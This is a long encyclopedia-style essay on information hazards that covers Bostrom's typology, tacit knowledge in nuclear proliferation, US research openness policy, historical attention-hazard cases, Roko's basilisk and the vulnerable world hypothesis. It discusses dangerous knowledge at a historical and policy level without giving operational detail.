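# Information Hazards and the Governance of Dangerous Knowledge

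## What an information hazard is

An information hazard is a risk that arises because true information spreads, or might spread. The usual example is the design of a powerful weapon, but the term also covers the address of a witness in hiding and the ending of a film. The subject belongs partly to philosophy and partly to practical policy. Scientists, journal editors, funders, software companies, AI developers and governments sometimes have to decide whether to look for a piece of knowledge, whether to publish it, and whom to let use it. Most of the debate concerns knowledge whose misuse could kill very many people or pose an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential.

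### The definition

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk created by "the dissemination or the potential dissemination" of facts that could cause harm or help someone cause it. Later writers have adopted this definition. Because it includes potential dissemination, an unpublished result in a laboratory notebook can already be a hazard.

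An information hazard arises only from true information. Bostrom leaves aside the harm that falsehoods do, as when patients take a cancer-causing drug they believe is safe, since many of the ways falsehoods harm people are obvious. Misinformation also calls for a different remedy, because a correction can undo a false belief, at least in principle, but making dangerous information more accurate makes it more useful to a wrongdoer. The definition also excludes commands. When a dictator orders an invasion, the harm comes from the order, not from any fact the soldiers learn.

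Some secrets are information hazards, but the two are not the same. A secret is anything someone withholds, for whatever reason. Bostrom quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who thought that many officials draw their power mainly from access to classified material, which gives them a motive for secrecy that has little to do with danger. Information can also be hazardous when it is available in any university library. Bostrom argues that drawing attention to a potent idea can raise the risk even when the idea is already "known", because it shortens the long search facing someone who wants a way to do harm.

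An information hazard may never cause harm. Convergence Analysis, a research group, gives the example of a paper on a technology that plausibly looks dangerous but turns out to be safe. Writing the paper can still have been an information hazard. To keep the term from being applied too broadly, the group recommends "potential information hazard" for cases where nobody has a specific reason to expect harm but it seems wise to bear the possibility in mind. It advises against calling the whole of biological research an information hazard, for instance. It also considers it a mistake to limit the term, as some people do, to knowledge that hurts the person who has it, such as a spoiler, because the most worrying cases harm many other people.

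Information that is hazardous for one party may be good for another. When the police learn where a criminal is hiding, the criminal suffers from an information hazard and the public gains. Bostrom does not count rightful harm of that kind as a risk, except from the criminal's point of view. The hazard also depends on who can act on the information. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) points out that even perfect knowledge of nuclear weapons is useful only to something like a state, whereas one person can exploit a flaw in a bank's software. A biological finding might be dangerous if a hostile government had it, but useless to a lone terrorist who lacks the money, equipment and skill. Judging the degree of hazard therefore takes more than the information alone; it requires some guess about who might use it and what they can already do.

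### Why knowledge is hard to govern

Governments have long experience with dangerous materials, but knowledge is much harder to control. Inspectors can weigh enriched uranium, lock it up and notice when some goes missing. Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, wrote in "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", an essay in Wired (2000), that nobody has to mine or refine an idea, and anybody can copy it. "Once they are out, they are out," he wrote. A journal can retract a paper, but its readers keep what they have learned, and nobody has a list of who they are. A mistaken decision to publish usually can't be reversed, whereas someone who wrongly keeps a finding secret can usually publish it later.

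Most of this knowledge is also dual-use, meaning it can serve both protective and harmful purposes. An account of how a common medicine works helps doctors and could, in principle, help someone who wanted to defeat the medicine. An alarming result may do good by prompting people to build a defence. Lewis and colleagues conclude that no "bright lines" separate biological information that could only do harm from information that is safe to share. They add that much of it is incremental and builds on published work, so a censor will often find that the decisive step was published years ago in a paper that raised no concern.

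Rules still have to define what they cover. Lewis and colleagues describe a US policy that applied to listed kinds of experiment on listed organisms, and remark that hazardous work outside both lists is easy to imagine. Joy thought nuclear technology had been a simpler case because its civil and military uses were reasonably separable and monitors could measure radioactivity. The fields that worried him, genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, had obvious commercial uses and were being developed almost entirely within companies.

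### Why a published method is not yet a capability

Dangerous knowledge is easier to contain because reading how to do something rarely makes a person able to do it. They also need tacit knowledge, practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to pass on in writing. The chemist Michael Polanyi, who brought the concept into the study of science, summed it up as "we can know more than we can tell". Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* gives the definitions that Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi use: explicit knowledge is what people can put into words or symbols and therefore store and copy, and tacit knowledge is what nobody has formulated, and perhaps nobody can.

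The best evidence comes from physics. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in the CIA's journal, Michael Aaron Dennis describes the early spread of the cyclotron, a particle accelerator. Its inventor, E. O. Lawrence, and the Berkeley group published many papers on it, yet builders elsewhere often failed until they hired one of Lawrence's students. The same thing happened on a larger scale with nuclear weapons. MacKenzie and Spinardi write in The Independent that the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos, the wartime bomb laboratory, because designing the bomb would be too easy, but the laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff.

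Dennis's most telling case is American. In 1952 the United States opened a second weapons laboratory, at Livermore, and gave its designers all the written knowledge from Los Alamos. Their first two tests failed, one of them so badly that the tower holding the device stayed standing. The Livermore group was also trying new designs and materials, which must explain some of the failure, but the foreign cases support the same conclusion. Soviet scientists had documents from the spy Klaus Fuchs and still needed four years, slightly longer than the Manhattan Project had taken. If news reports are right, China gave Pakistan blueprints and enough enriched uranium for two bombs in 1982, which seems to have done little to speed up the Pakistani programme.

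All of these programmes eventually got their weapon. Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge probably won't stop a determined programme, but that it makes early failures more likely, raises the cost and gives others more time to respond.

The barrier can also rise as skills die out, or fall as equipment replaces them. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argue that if designers stopped designing and trained no successors, nuclear weapons would in a qualified sense have been uninvented, whatever written records remained. Dennis writes that the polymerase chain reaction, the standard method for copying DNA, at first needed a technician with "golden hands" in each laboratory, but laboratories now buy a machine to do it.

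Researchers disagree about how much skill biology still requires. Synthetic biologists say they aim to make biology easier to engineer, but *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* points out that success would increase the dual-use threat, because the need for tacit knowledge makes the field harder for outsiders to misuse. Enthusiasts who advertise how easy biology is becoming are therefore unintentionally making the case for controls on it. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* treats the claim that biology is getting ever easier as a set of "myths" that policymakers have accepted too readily. The practical question when deciding whether to publish is how much skill a reader would still need to cause harm with the information, and how long that will remain the case.

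### The presumption of openness

Anyone who proposes to restrict knowledge starts at a disadvantage, and most scientists think that is right. Researchers need to see one another's work to build on it and find its mistakes. Their incentives also favor openness. Lewis and colleagues note that funders increasingly require researchers to put their data in the public domain, and that universities seldom grant tenure for unpublished papers. Germany's constitution protects freedom of research.

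In the United States the norm has been written policy since the Cold War. President Reagan issued National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), the *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*, in 1985, when officials feared that the Soviet bloc was harvesting American research for military use. A 1982 National Academy of Sciences study had found a significant transfer of technology to the Soviet Union, but universities and open scientific communication accounted for only a minor part of it. The directive therefore leaves the products of fundamental research unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". Fundamental research here means basic and applied science whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share, as opposed to proprietary work and industrial development, design and production. If national security requires control over federally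 funded fundamental research, agencies may restrict it only by classifying it, and each agency must decide whether to do so before it awards the grant.

In announcing the policy, the White House (1985) acknowledged a widespread concern that efforts to keep sensitive technology from adversaries could restrain the free exchange of fundamental science. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, reported that academics were relieved but that the policy had a loophole. The text does leave some room for restrictions, because agencies must periodically review existing grants for possible classification and the ban on other restrictions exempts those provided for in existing statutes.

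The Department of War still uses the directive's definition of fundamental research in its *Component Decision Matrix to Inform Fundamental Research Proposal Mitigation Decisions* (2026), though the same document bars the department's money from research done in collaboration with a long list of foreign entities. The White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026) describes American research as open and more secure than before, and plans automated vetting of proposals and, where appropriate, continuous monitoring of funded projects. McKenzie (2026), in *Research Groups Urge NSF to Refine International Collaboration Restrictions*, reports that the National Science Foundation, a federal research funder, has dropped some of its most controversial proposed restrictions, but that research organisations still expect the rest to discourage collaborations that benefit the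 country. These newer measures mostly govern partners and money. They leave anyone free to read the findings, which is the freedom NSDD-189 was written to protect.

Bostrom catalogues the ways in which truth can hurt but ends up close to the same presumption. Bostrom writes that in many cases the best response to an information hazard is no response. The benefits of information may be so large that society invests too little in it even after accounting for every hazard, and ignorance has its own dangers, which are often greater. When a hazard does call for a response, there are alternatives to suppression. A funder can spend less on a line of work, and where the danger comes from people knowing half the story, the remedy may be to tell them the rest. Bostrom also suggests that the strongest reason for an uncompromising commitment to openness might itself be an information hazard, because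 norms of truthfulness are fragile and each convenient exception could weaken them.

### Joy's case for relinquishment

Joy wanted a much larger exception. Twentieth-century weapons of mass destruction came largely from government laboratories, but Joy feared that with genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, knowledge alone could be enough for mass destruction, and that some of the products might copy themselves. Joy considered settling other planets, but thought this would leave most people behind and that the danger might well follow the settlers. Joy also thought defensive shields would not be ready in time, and that developing them would be at least as dangerous as the technologies they guarded against. Joy therefore argued for "relinquishment", which meant giving up the most dangerous technologies by "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

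Joy's precedent was the United States' unilateral abandonment of biological weapons, on the reasoning that they would take enormous effort to create and that rogue states and terrorists could then copy them easily. Treaties banning biological and chemical weapons followed. This precedent only partly supports Joy's proposal. Governments gave up a class of weapons without giving up the underlying biology, but Joy was asking them to give up part of the science, in fields where, on Joy's own account, commercial and military uses can't be separated. Joy conceded that checking compliance would require scientists willing to blow the whistle on their employers and inspection on an unprecedented scale, which would compromise privacy and trade secrets.

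In *Promise and Peril*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2000) replied that these technologies were inevitable and that ethical guidelines and responsible oversight were the better course. "Inevitable" may be too strong, since their development depends on funding and on people's choices. Still, his objection is a good one when a single country or company stops alone, because others may find the same thing a little later. Bostrom cites Joy's essay as a well-known attempt to take the hazards of knowledge seriously, but he also presents the case for free inquiry and does not choose between them.

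### Who can restrict knowledge, and at which point

Between publishing everything and giving up whole fields lie many smaller decisions, and they fall at four points.

The earliest chance to control an information hazard comes before the research begins. Scientists can decline to do an experiment, funders can refuse to pay for it, and a government can classify the project. Acting this early means nobody has to withdraw findings later, but people can't be certain what the work would have found. Lewis and colleagues favour deciding early where people can foresee the danger, because a public quarrel over a finished paper draws attention to its contents.

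Before publication, only a few people know a result. Authors can leave out details, editors can reject the paper, and states can try to restrict publication by law, as the Dutch government did when it applied export controls to influenza research.

Control at the point of access is looser. Those who hold the information share it with only some people, or with some people sooner than others. A database operator can check who its users are, someone who finds a software flaw can tell the manufacturer before the public, and an AI company can limit what its model will help with.

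Finally, rivals can agree to hold back together, which addresses the worry that whoever stops alone just loses the race. In its 2026 strategy, the White House accepts that "cooperative mutual restraint" sometimes serves American interests, and cites the bans on biological and chemical weapons and on stationing weapons of mass destruction in space. It also promises to stay ready in case the other side breaks the agreement.

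## How true information does harm

Which controls can work depends on how the information would do harm. Bostrom classifies information hazards both by the form in which the information is transmitted and by the kind of harm it could cause.

### Six ways information travels

A data hazard is a risk from specific details, such as a blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon. An idea hazard comes from a general idea without the details. The idea of using fission to make a bomb might be enough to guide a well-prepared developer, and a demonstration that somebody has built one is even more useful. An attention hazard comes from pointing to a potent possibility that is already known. If a government's public discussion of defence dwells on viruses, an enemy may conclude that viruses are more promising than explosives or chemicals. Bostrom concludes that the better defenders become at identifying their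 worst weakness, the more useful their conclusions are to an attacker.

People easily overlook the other modes. In a template hazard, people or organisations copy what they see, often without noticing, as when a child picks up the habits of a bad role model or a company imitates a competitor's internal structure. In a signaling hazard, an action reveals something about whoever takes it. Some subjects attract cranks, so a serious academic who takes one up may look flaky. If the ablest researchers stay away for that reason, an important subject is neglected. An evocation hazard comes from how information is presented, because a vivid account can trigger mental processes that a dry report of the same facts would not.

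The most important hazards from dangerous technologies involve data, ideas and attention, and they call for different precautions. An author who deletes the methods from a paper withholds the data but still reveals the idea. Even a paper with nothing new in it can create an attention hazard by drawing notice to dangerous information that is already public.

### Six groups of harm

The second list is longer, and much of it has little to do with weapons or laboratories.

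| Group | Hazards in it | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial risks | Competitiveness, enemy, intellectual property, commitment, knowing too much | A burglar learns when a family will be away |
| Social organisation and markets | Norm, information asymmetry, unveiling, recognition | Two partners stop cooperating once they know which deal will be their last |
| Irrationality and error | Ideological, distraction and temptation, role model, biasing, de-biasing, neuropsychological, information-burying | Lawyers hide an incriminating document among thousands of irrelevant ones |
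| Valued states and activities | Psychological reaction, disappointment, spoiler, mindset, belief-constituted value, embarrassment | A relative gives away the result of a recorded match |
| Information technology systems | Information system, infrastructure failure, infrastructure misuse, artificial intelligence | A worse government inherits its predecessor's database of citizens |
| Development | Development | Basic physics makes nuclear weapons possible |

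Hazards of error and spoiled pleasure can be serious. In 1997, ambulances took 685 Japanese children to hospital after a television cartoon showed an explosion with a strobe effect, though Bostrom reports no lasting damage. But the hazards relevant to powerful technologies are mostly those of rivalry, social expectations and development.

A competitiveness hazard is the risk that a competitor gains by learning something. The competitor may bear no ill will, as when a rival job applicant gets the job by knowing more. When the other party may intend harm, the risk is an enemy hazard. A country's own research can create an enemy hazard, because spies and observers copy what its laboratories invent. Bostrom suggests that the United States might do well not to press ahead with electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics, because it relies unusually heavily on electronics and its adversaries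 would gain more from such weapons.

Information can also weaken the person who acquires it. In a commitment hazard, learning something makes a party less able to commit credibly to a course of action. In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who puts on a blindfold can't judge when to swerve, so a rational opponent gives way. Similarly, a blackmailer can't extort money from a victim who never hears the threat.

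True information can also weaken nuclear threats. Few would believe a threat to launch a nuclear first strike, because carrying it out would be ruinous for the side that made it. A threat to take steps that moderately raise the risk of war is less dangerous to carry out and therefore easier to believe, but it depends on uncertainty about what would happen in a crisis. Suppose country A learns whether its own leaders would launch in a crisis, and country B knows that A has learned this. If A had learned that they would, it would hesitate to provoke a crisis, since B might not back down. So if A does provoke one, B can infer that A probably won't launch, and B has less reason to yield. Bostrom thinks this kind of reasoning may have led the superpowers to keep their Cold War postures somewhat ambiguous.

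A norm hazard arises when information upsets the shared expectations that sustain a social norm. Where corruption is rare, honest people do well because they expect honesty from others. A true report that bribery is spreading could persuade them that only fools stay honest, which would spread bribery further.

True information can mislead a crowd even when everyone in it reasons sensibly. Bostrom imagines hundreds of cars driving to a music festival and reaching a junction where vandals have damaged the signs. Each driver has a private hunch that is right two times in three. The first two cars turn right. The third driver has a hunch that the festival is to the left, but two hunches outweigh one, so the third car also turns right, and so does every car behind it. The chance that the first two drivers are both wrong is 1/3 × 1/3, or one in nine, and in that case everyone gets lost. If thick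 fog hid the cars ahead, the drivers would follow their own hunches and about two thirds of them would arrive.

An information-asymmetry hazard is the risk that trade breaks down because one side of a transaction learns something the other doesn't know. If genetic tests told customers their risk of disease and the law kept the results from insurers, people at high risk would buy more cover. Insurers would raise premiums, people at low risk would leave, and premiums would have to rise again, until in the extreme case the market collapsed. Bostrom concedes that the extreme case is unrealistic, because much of the variation in health isn't genetic. Publicly funded health care for everyone would remove the problem without suppressing any test results.

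A development hazard is a risk that comes from progress in a field and doesn't depend on any particular rival. Much of the physics behind the atomic bomb came from people who were just curious about particles. Better lie detection and face recognition, combined with a science that could predict unrest, might help make a dictatorship permanent. Even advances that cut infant mortality count, because they might lead to overpopulation. Bostrom adds that a development can carry a risk and still be well worth pursuing.

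### Why inventing faster can leave a leader worse off

Bostrom accepts that the country with the best weapons is sometimes right to keep inventing, because new discoveries can keep it ahead as older ones leak. He also describes circumstances in which it would be safer to slow its research, even if it could continue at no cost.

The argument concerns a country so far ahead in weapons technology that it faces little serious threat. More research would add only a little to its security but would widen its lead, and leaks may increase as the lead grows. Perhaps no country can keep more than about one generation of weapons secret. Suppose the leader introduces a new generation every decade and stays one generation ahead of its rival. After thirty years, both have advanced three generations. If the leader had worked twice as fast, both would have advanced six. The leader would still be one generation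 ahead, but any war between the two would involve far more destructive weapons.

Whether faster research gives the leading country a lasting advantage depends on how steeply leaks rise as its lead grows. Bostrom offers no model of this, but simple arithmetic shows the difference. Suppose there is no limit to the lead that secrecy can preserve, and the rival closes half the gap every decade by copying. A leader that adds one generation of weapons per decade will settle at a lead of one generation, because the gap widens to two and the rival then closes half of it. A leader that adds two per decade will settle at a lead of two. Faster research then does produce a bigger lead, but it also hurries both countries towards worse weapons. The extra effort brings no lasting advantage only if there is a limit to the lead that secrecy can preserve.

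The leader may also run out of things to invent. Bostrom thinks the hydrogen bomb may be close to the best possible weapon of mass destruction for deterrence. Once a technology reaches such a limit, rivals can catch up. A country that wants to stay ahead for as long as possible should therefore advance only as fast as it must to keep an acceptable lead. This requires knowing how far behind its rivals are, and in the race for the fission bomb, people feared that nobody knew.

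### How good is the evidence for attention hazards?

Attention hazards invite more doubt than the other kinds because the information is already public, so evidence that they are real would be valuable. Lewis and colleagues present two historical cases as fact. In the first, Japan learned from the Geneva Protocol that Western powers thought biological weapons useful, and this inspired its own programme. In the second, American concern about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start one. Both claims have some support, but the historical evidence is less clear than this account suggests.

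The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war. Shiro Ishii, a Japanese army doctor, later founded a network of biological warfare laboratories, including Unit 731 in occupied Manchuria, whose staff killed at least 3,000 prisoners. According to Tsuchiya (2005), Ishii reasoned from the ban that the weapons might be hugely powerful, and began lobbying his superiors to develop them. But Tsuchiya cites no source for this reasoning, and Tsuneishi (2005), in *Unit 731 and the Japanese Imperial Army's Biological Warfare Program*, writes only that "it is said" that the signing of the Protocol first convinced Ishii.

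Sheldon Harris's chapter in *Military Medical Ethics* describes Ishii as a convert to biological weapons by 1926, which fits the date of the Protocol. But Harris attributes the programme to Ishii's ultranationalism and career ambition, and leaves out the Protocol. Tsuchiya also mentions ambition, since Ishii hoped that a powerful weapon would raise the standing of army doctors. The idea of germ warfare also predated the treaty. In 1921 the Italian general Giulio Douhet wrote that aircraft could ravage a whole country with chemical and bacteriological weapons. Ishii's laboratory opened only in 1932, after he had spent two years touring Western research facilities and Japan had seized Manchuria. The ban probably caught Ishii's interest, or gave him an argument to use on his superiors, but much else had to happen before there was a programme.

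The weapons disappointed the army. Ishii reported in 1941 that spreading disease deliberately was "not as easy as some people think". Tsuneishi writes that attacks in a campaign the following year caused more than 10,000 casualties, all of them Japanese soldiers, and that the general staff lost confidence in the weapons. But prisoners had already died in the experiments, so an idea can attract a lot of harmful effort even if it leads to a poor weapon.

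The evidence on al-Qaeda is better because it comes from inside the group. In April 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy, wrote to the head of its military committee about chemical and biological weapons. He said the group had become aware of these weapons only "when the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly expressing concern about how easily they could be made. His account closely fits the definition of an attention hazard. The message was private and dates from the month before the programme began. A journalist later found it on a computer bought in Kabul, and the Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program* quotes it.

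Even so, the message doesn't show that American warnings created the ambition. Al-Qaeda had set up a committee on weapons of mass destruction in the early 1990s, and in 1998 bin Laden called acquiring them a religious duty. Harmouch (2026) attributes the group's work on such weapons to a "longstanding ambition". George Tenet, a former CIA director, traced its interest to the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. It is unclear whose warnings Zawahiri had in mind. The Combating Terrorism Center article suggests they were "possibly" those of William Cohen, the US defense secretary, who had held up a bag of sugar on television in 1997 to show how little anthrax would kill half of Washington.

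The warnings seem to have steered an existing ambition towards a particular kind of weapon, roughly as Bostrom's account of the attacker's search suggests. They had also made the work sound easier than it was. The project began with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000, its first scientist failed to obtain a dangerous strain, and the group abandoned its laboratory when American-led forces entered Afghanistan in 2001.

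Two cases can't show how often this happens. Historians look for a warning's influence where a weapons programme followed. Nobody records the warnings that every potential attacker ignored, and attacks that a warning helped to prevent are just as hard to count.

### When suppression backfires

Talking about a danger can make it worse, but so can trying to suppress discussion of it, because an adversary may notice the attempt. Bostrom argues that someone who discovers an enemy trying hard to hide an idea may infer that the idea is valuable and put more effort into exploring it. His example of a failed ban is *Spycatcher*, the memoirs of Peter Wright, a former officer of the British security service MI5. Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban the book in the 1980s, and it became a bestseller despite being, in Bostrom's opinion, rather dull.

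A public dispute over a finished scientific paper draws attention to its contents. Lewis and colleagues warn that wrongdoers can also learn from the dispute which approaches experts consider most dangerous, and that it may encourage researchers who want notoriety or citations to produce similar work.

The best-known example on the internet is Roko's basilisk. In July 2010 a user called Roko argued on LessWrong, a discussion site devoted to rationality and artificial intelligence, that a powerful future AI might punish people who had known it could exist but had not helped to bring it about. Anyone who read the post would then be at risk. But once such an AI existed, it would gain nothing by punishing people, because punishment could not change what they had already done. Defenders of the argument have to assume an unusual theory of rational choice to answer this objection. Eliezer Yudkowsky,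 the site's founder, deleted the post and banned discussion of the idea there for about five years.

The ban made the basilisk famous. It suggested that people who thought hard about AI took the threat seriously, and journalists and other websites spread the story to far more people than the original post could have reached. Yudkowsky later wrote that he had not believed the argument, but had objected to someone publishing an idea they believed was hazardous.

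Bostrom's category of ideological hazard explains how the basilisk could be an information hazard even though an unsound argument isn't true information. He imagines Bob, who is determined to do whatever a certain scripture commands but doesn't know that it commands people to drink sea water. The command is bad advice, but Bob could be harmed by learning the true fact that the scripture contains it. Similarly, it is true that the basilisk argument exists, and hearing of it could distress somebody who already held the beliefs it relies on.

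Successful suppression, such as an editor quietly persuading an author to drop a paragraph, usually goes unreported. The well-known cases are therefore mostly failures, and they can't show how often suppression works. They do suggest that a public ban works poorly once copies are in circulation.

### Where the typology falls short

Bostrom does not try to establish how common or how serious the various harms are. His catalogue ranges from human extinction to a spoiled football match, and he gives no method for ranking the harms in between. The fact that a hazard has a name is therefore not evidence that it is large or likely.

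The categories also overlap. A commitment hazard may also be an enemy hazard, and Bostrom calls the line between development hazards and adversarial ones "somewhat vague". He discusses artificial intelligence under information technology, but says that most of its risks are not information-system hazards and enter the scheme in the same way as those of any other dangerous technology. The overlap matters little if the aim is to notice dangers that one might have missed, but anyone who tried to measure a risk by counting the headings it falls under would count the same harm several times.

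The everyday word "infohazard" causes more trouble. In an entry on the Alignment Forum, a website for research on AI safety, it covers both instructions for a dangerous device and an idea that causes great mental harm. In casual use it can mean almost anything alarming or awkward. Someone who calls a subject an infohazard is claiming that it is too dangerous to examine, and other people can't check the claim without examining it, so the word can end a discussion before anyone has given a reason. Excessive controls on information are also dangerous, according to the same entry.

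The typology helps here because a person can usually say whether they are worried about details, a general idea or publicity, and roughly who might do the harm, without revealing the information itself. If they can't say that much, the case for withholding the information is weak.

### One finding under several headings

Suppose engineers at an electricity company discover that a flaw in a popular make of meter would let an intruder cut off power to a city. Their working notes are a data hazard. Merely stating that such an attack is possible is an idea hazard, because a skilled intruder would then know there is a flaw to find. If someone had described the flaw years ago in an obscure journal, a press conference about it would create an attention hazard, and a film of a darkened hospital ward might add an evocation hazard. Even recalling every meter without explanation would be a signaling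 hazard, since it would suggest that the company knew something was badly wrong.

The harms differ too. Learning of the flaw would strengthen a hostile state, which makes it an enemy hazard. The manufacturer faces a competitiveness hazard, because rival firms could use the news to win its customers. As long as the manufacturer knows which meters are faulty and buyers don't, there is an information asymmetry, and buyers who suspect this may distrust sound meters too. A government that had promised to stand firm against a neighbour might find its promise less convincing once it knew how exposed its cities were and the neighbour knew that it knew. And if the technique worked on many other kinds of equipment and all sorts of people could misuse it, it would be a development hazard.

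Sorting the finding this way shows that the remedies conflict. Leaving the details out of a public report addresses the data hazard but not the idea hazard. Telling every buyer removes the information asymmetry but worsens the enemy hazard. A quiet recall avoids publicity, but an observant intruder may wonder what prompted it. An engineer who labeled the finding only as an "infohazard" might have locked up the notes and done nothing more.

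## How knowledge could threaten civilisation

People recover from most of the harms in Bostrom's catalogue, even a citywide power cut. The case for strict controls on knowledge rests mainly on a few harms from which civilisation might never recover. Several writers have classified these, each for a different purpose.

### Classifying the worst outcomes

Bostrom (2002) argued in *Existential Risks* that existential risks form a distinct category, and complained that scholars had written less about them than about the habits of the dung fly. He sorted risks by how many people they affect and how badly. A car theft, for example, affects one person, who recovers from the loss, whereas genocide destroys a whole people. An existential risk threatens comparable harm to all of humanity and its descendants.

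He divided existential risks into four classes. In a bang, a sudden accident or attack wipes out intelligent life. In a crunch, people survive but never develop into "posthumanity", a civilisation with abilities far beyond present ones. In a shriek, they reach posthumanity but achieve only a narrow part of what was possible and desirable, perhaps because a repressive world government takes over. In a whimper, an advanced civilisation gradually loses the things people value, for instance because competition rewards those who give them up.

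In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) replaced these with classes based on technological maturity, the point at which a civilisation has nearly as much productivity and control over nature as it could ever achieve. Humanity might go extinct before then. It might stagnate permanently, through a collapse without recovery, a plateau or an endless cycle of collapses. It might reach maturity in an irreparably flawed way, as in a rich world run by machines that feel nothing. Or it might reach maturity with good prospects and later ruin them. Bostrom used these classes to argue that humanity could survive and still lose about as much as it would through extinction.

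Both schemes sort outcomes, which helps in judging how much a disaster would matter but helps little in preventing one. *Classifying Global Catastrophic Risks* (Avin and colleagues, 2018) instead divides each scenario into the critical system that fails, the way the damage spreads around the world, and the reason people fail to prevent or limit it. For example, an asteroid that nobody had the means to deflect might throw up dust that blocks sunlight and ruins harvests everywhere. A huge volcanic eruption could ruin harvests in the same way, so a food supply that didn't need sunlight would help against both. The scheme helps researchers find shared weaknesses like this one, as well as gaps in their knowledge.

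In 2020 Owen Cotton-Barratt, Max Daniel and Anders Sandberg divided extinction risks into three stages, each with its own defence. Prevention stops a disaster from starting, response stops it from growing into a global catastrophe, and resilience stops a global catastrophe from reaching everyone. The scheme is meant to help people decide where to spend effort. If each defence stopped nine in ten of the threats that reached it, only one threat in a thousand would get through all three.

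Some newer schemes cover a single technology. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, describes dangers from AI along seven dimensions, such as whether anyone intends the harm, so that planners can match precautions to each danger. Assigning the labels still takes judgement. Chin classes the misuse of AI to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons as a danger whose effects stay mostly with those directly involved, which seems wrong for a biological weapon that starts an epidemic.

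### Where the spread of information matters

Many existential risks depend little on what people learn. Nobody needs knowledge to cause an asteroid impact or a volcanic eruption. The danger of nuclear war now comes mostly from states that already have the weapons, so keeping the designs secret may limit how many more countries acquire them but won't stop the existing nuclear states from fighting. A permanent tyranny depends on who holds power, although surveillance technology could help it last. If a physics experiment could destroy the planet, the danger would come from running it, and publishing the plans beforehand might let someone spot the mistake.

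The spread of information matters most for deliberate misuse, which is one of the bangs, and mainly at the origin stage of the three-stage scheme. In 2002 Bostrom put the misuse of self-replicating nanotechnology first among the bangs and also listed engineered disease. Like Joy, he worried that nanotechnology might need no rare materials or large, conspicuous factories. He found it hard to see how anyone could contain dangerous results from open biotechnology research. Researchers had recently made a mouse virus far deadlier by accident, then quickly published the work.

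These are also the risks that people understand least. *Extinction of the human species*, a literature review, finds that natural threats are extremely unlikely to wipe out humanity and that human-made threats are much more uncertain. According to the review, nuclear war and pandemics are well worth preventing, but it is unclear whether they could plausibly kill everyone.

### The urn of inventions

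Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) makes the best-known argument that a discovery could doom a civilisation. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey ones are harmful or mixed, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back, because they can't uninvent a technology. Nobody has drawn a black ball yet, which Bostrom puts down to luck.

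Bostrom's main example is a thought experiment called "easy nukes". The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. A bomb later turned out to need kilograms of material that is very hard to make, and Bostrom asks what would have happened if it had needed only glass, metal and a battery.

In this imaginary history Szilard wants to keep the discovery secret, but few colleagues will agree to stop publishing unless he explains the danger, and explaining it spreads the idea. If he persuades the government to ban nuclear physics outside guarded laboratories, the expelled physicists wonder why, and some work it out. Others leak the secret to impress their friends or to protest against the ban, and scientists abroad discover it for themselves. After the first cities burn, governments confiscate glass and batteries, search homes and execute people who hoard the materials.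 Bostrom calls this the optimistic version. In the pessimistic one, society breaks up into factions that fight civil wars with nuclear weapons.

The vulnerable world hypothesis, which generalises from this story, is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features. States can't reliably stop individuals from committing serious crimes. Countries can't reliably cooperate when vital security interests are at stake. And people's motives vary widely: many act from self-interest, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it.

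Devastation here means the death of at least 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. A loss of 15 percent would be more than double the share of humanity killed by the two world wars and the 1918 influenza combined. Devastation on this scale would still be well short of an existential catastrophe. Bostrom chose the lower threshold because he wanted to know what might justify drastic changes in government, and a disaster could justify them without being permanent.

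### Four kinds of vulnerability

"Easy nukes" is a Type-1 vulnerability, in which individuals or small groups can cause mass destruction too easily. What counts as too easy depends on how much damage an attack would do. Most cities would probably survive if five moderately skilled people needed a year to build one small bomb, but if the same effort could release a disease that killed billions, a single success would be enough to devastate civilisation.

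In a Type-2a vulnerability, a few powerful actors have a reason to do something devastating. During the Cold War, each superpower could hide missiles in submarines, so neither could expect to strike first and escape retaliation. If submarines had been easy to track, each side would have had a reason to attack first.

In a Type-2b vulnerability, a great many people each do slight damage that adds up to a disaster. Bostrom imagines a climate so sensitive that ordinary use of fossil fuels warms the planet by 15 or 20 degrees instead of about three. Nobody needs to want the disaster, because each person gains a little by contributing to it.

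Finally, a Type-0 vulnerability is a technology with a hidden flaw that causes devastation by accident. Before the first atomic test in 1945, scientists calculated whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and concluded correctly that it would not. In 1954 they predicted that a hydrogen bomb would yield 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had misjudged how one of its ingredients would behave. Bostrom remarks that it was lucky they made their mistake in the second calculation rather than the first. A case counts as Type-0 only if well-coordinated decision-makers would also have gone ahead. If the people involved took a known risk because they feared a rival would get there first, the case is Type-2a.

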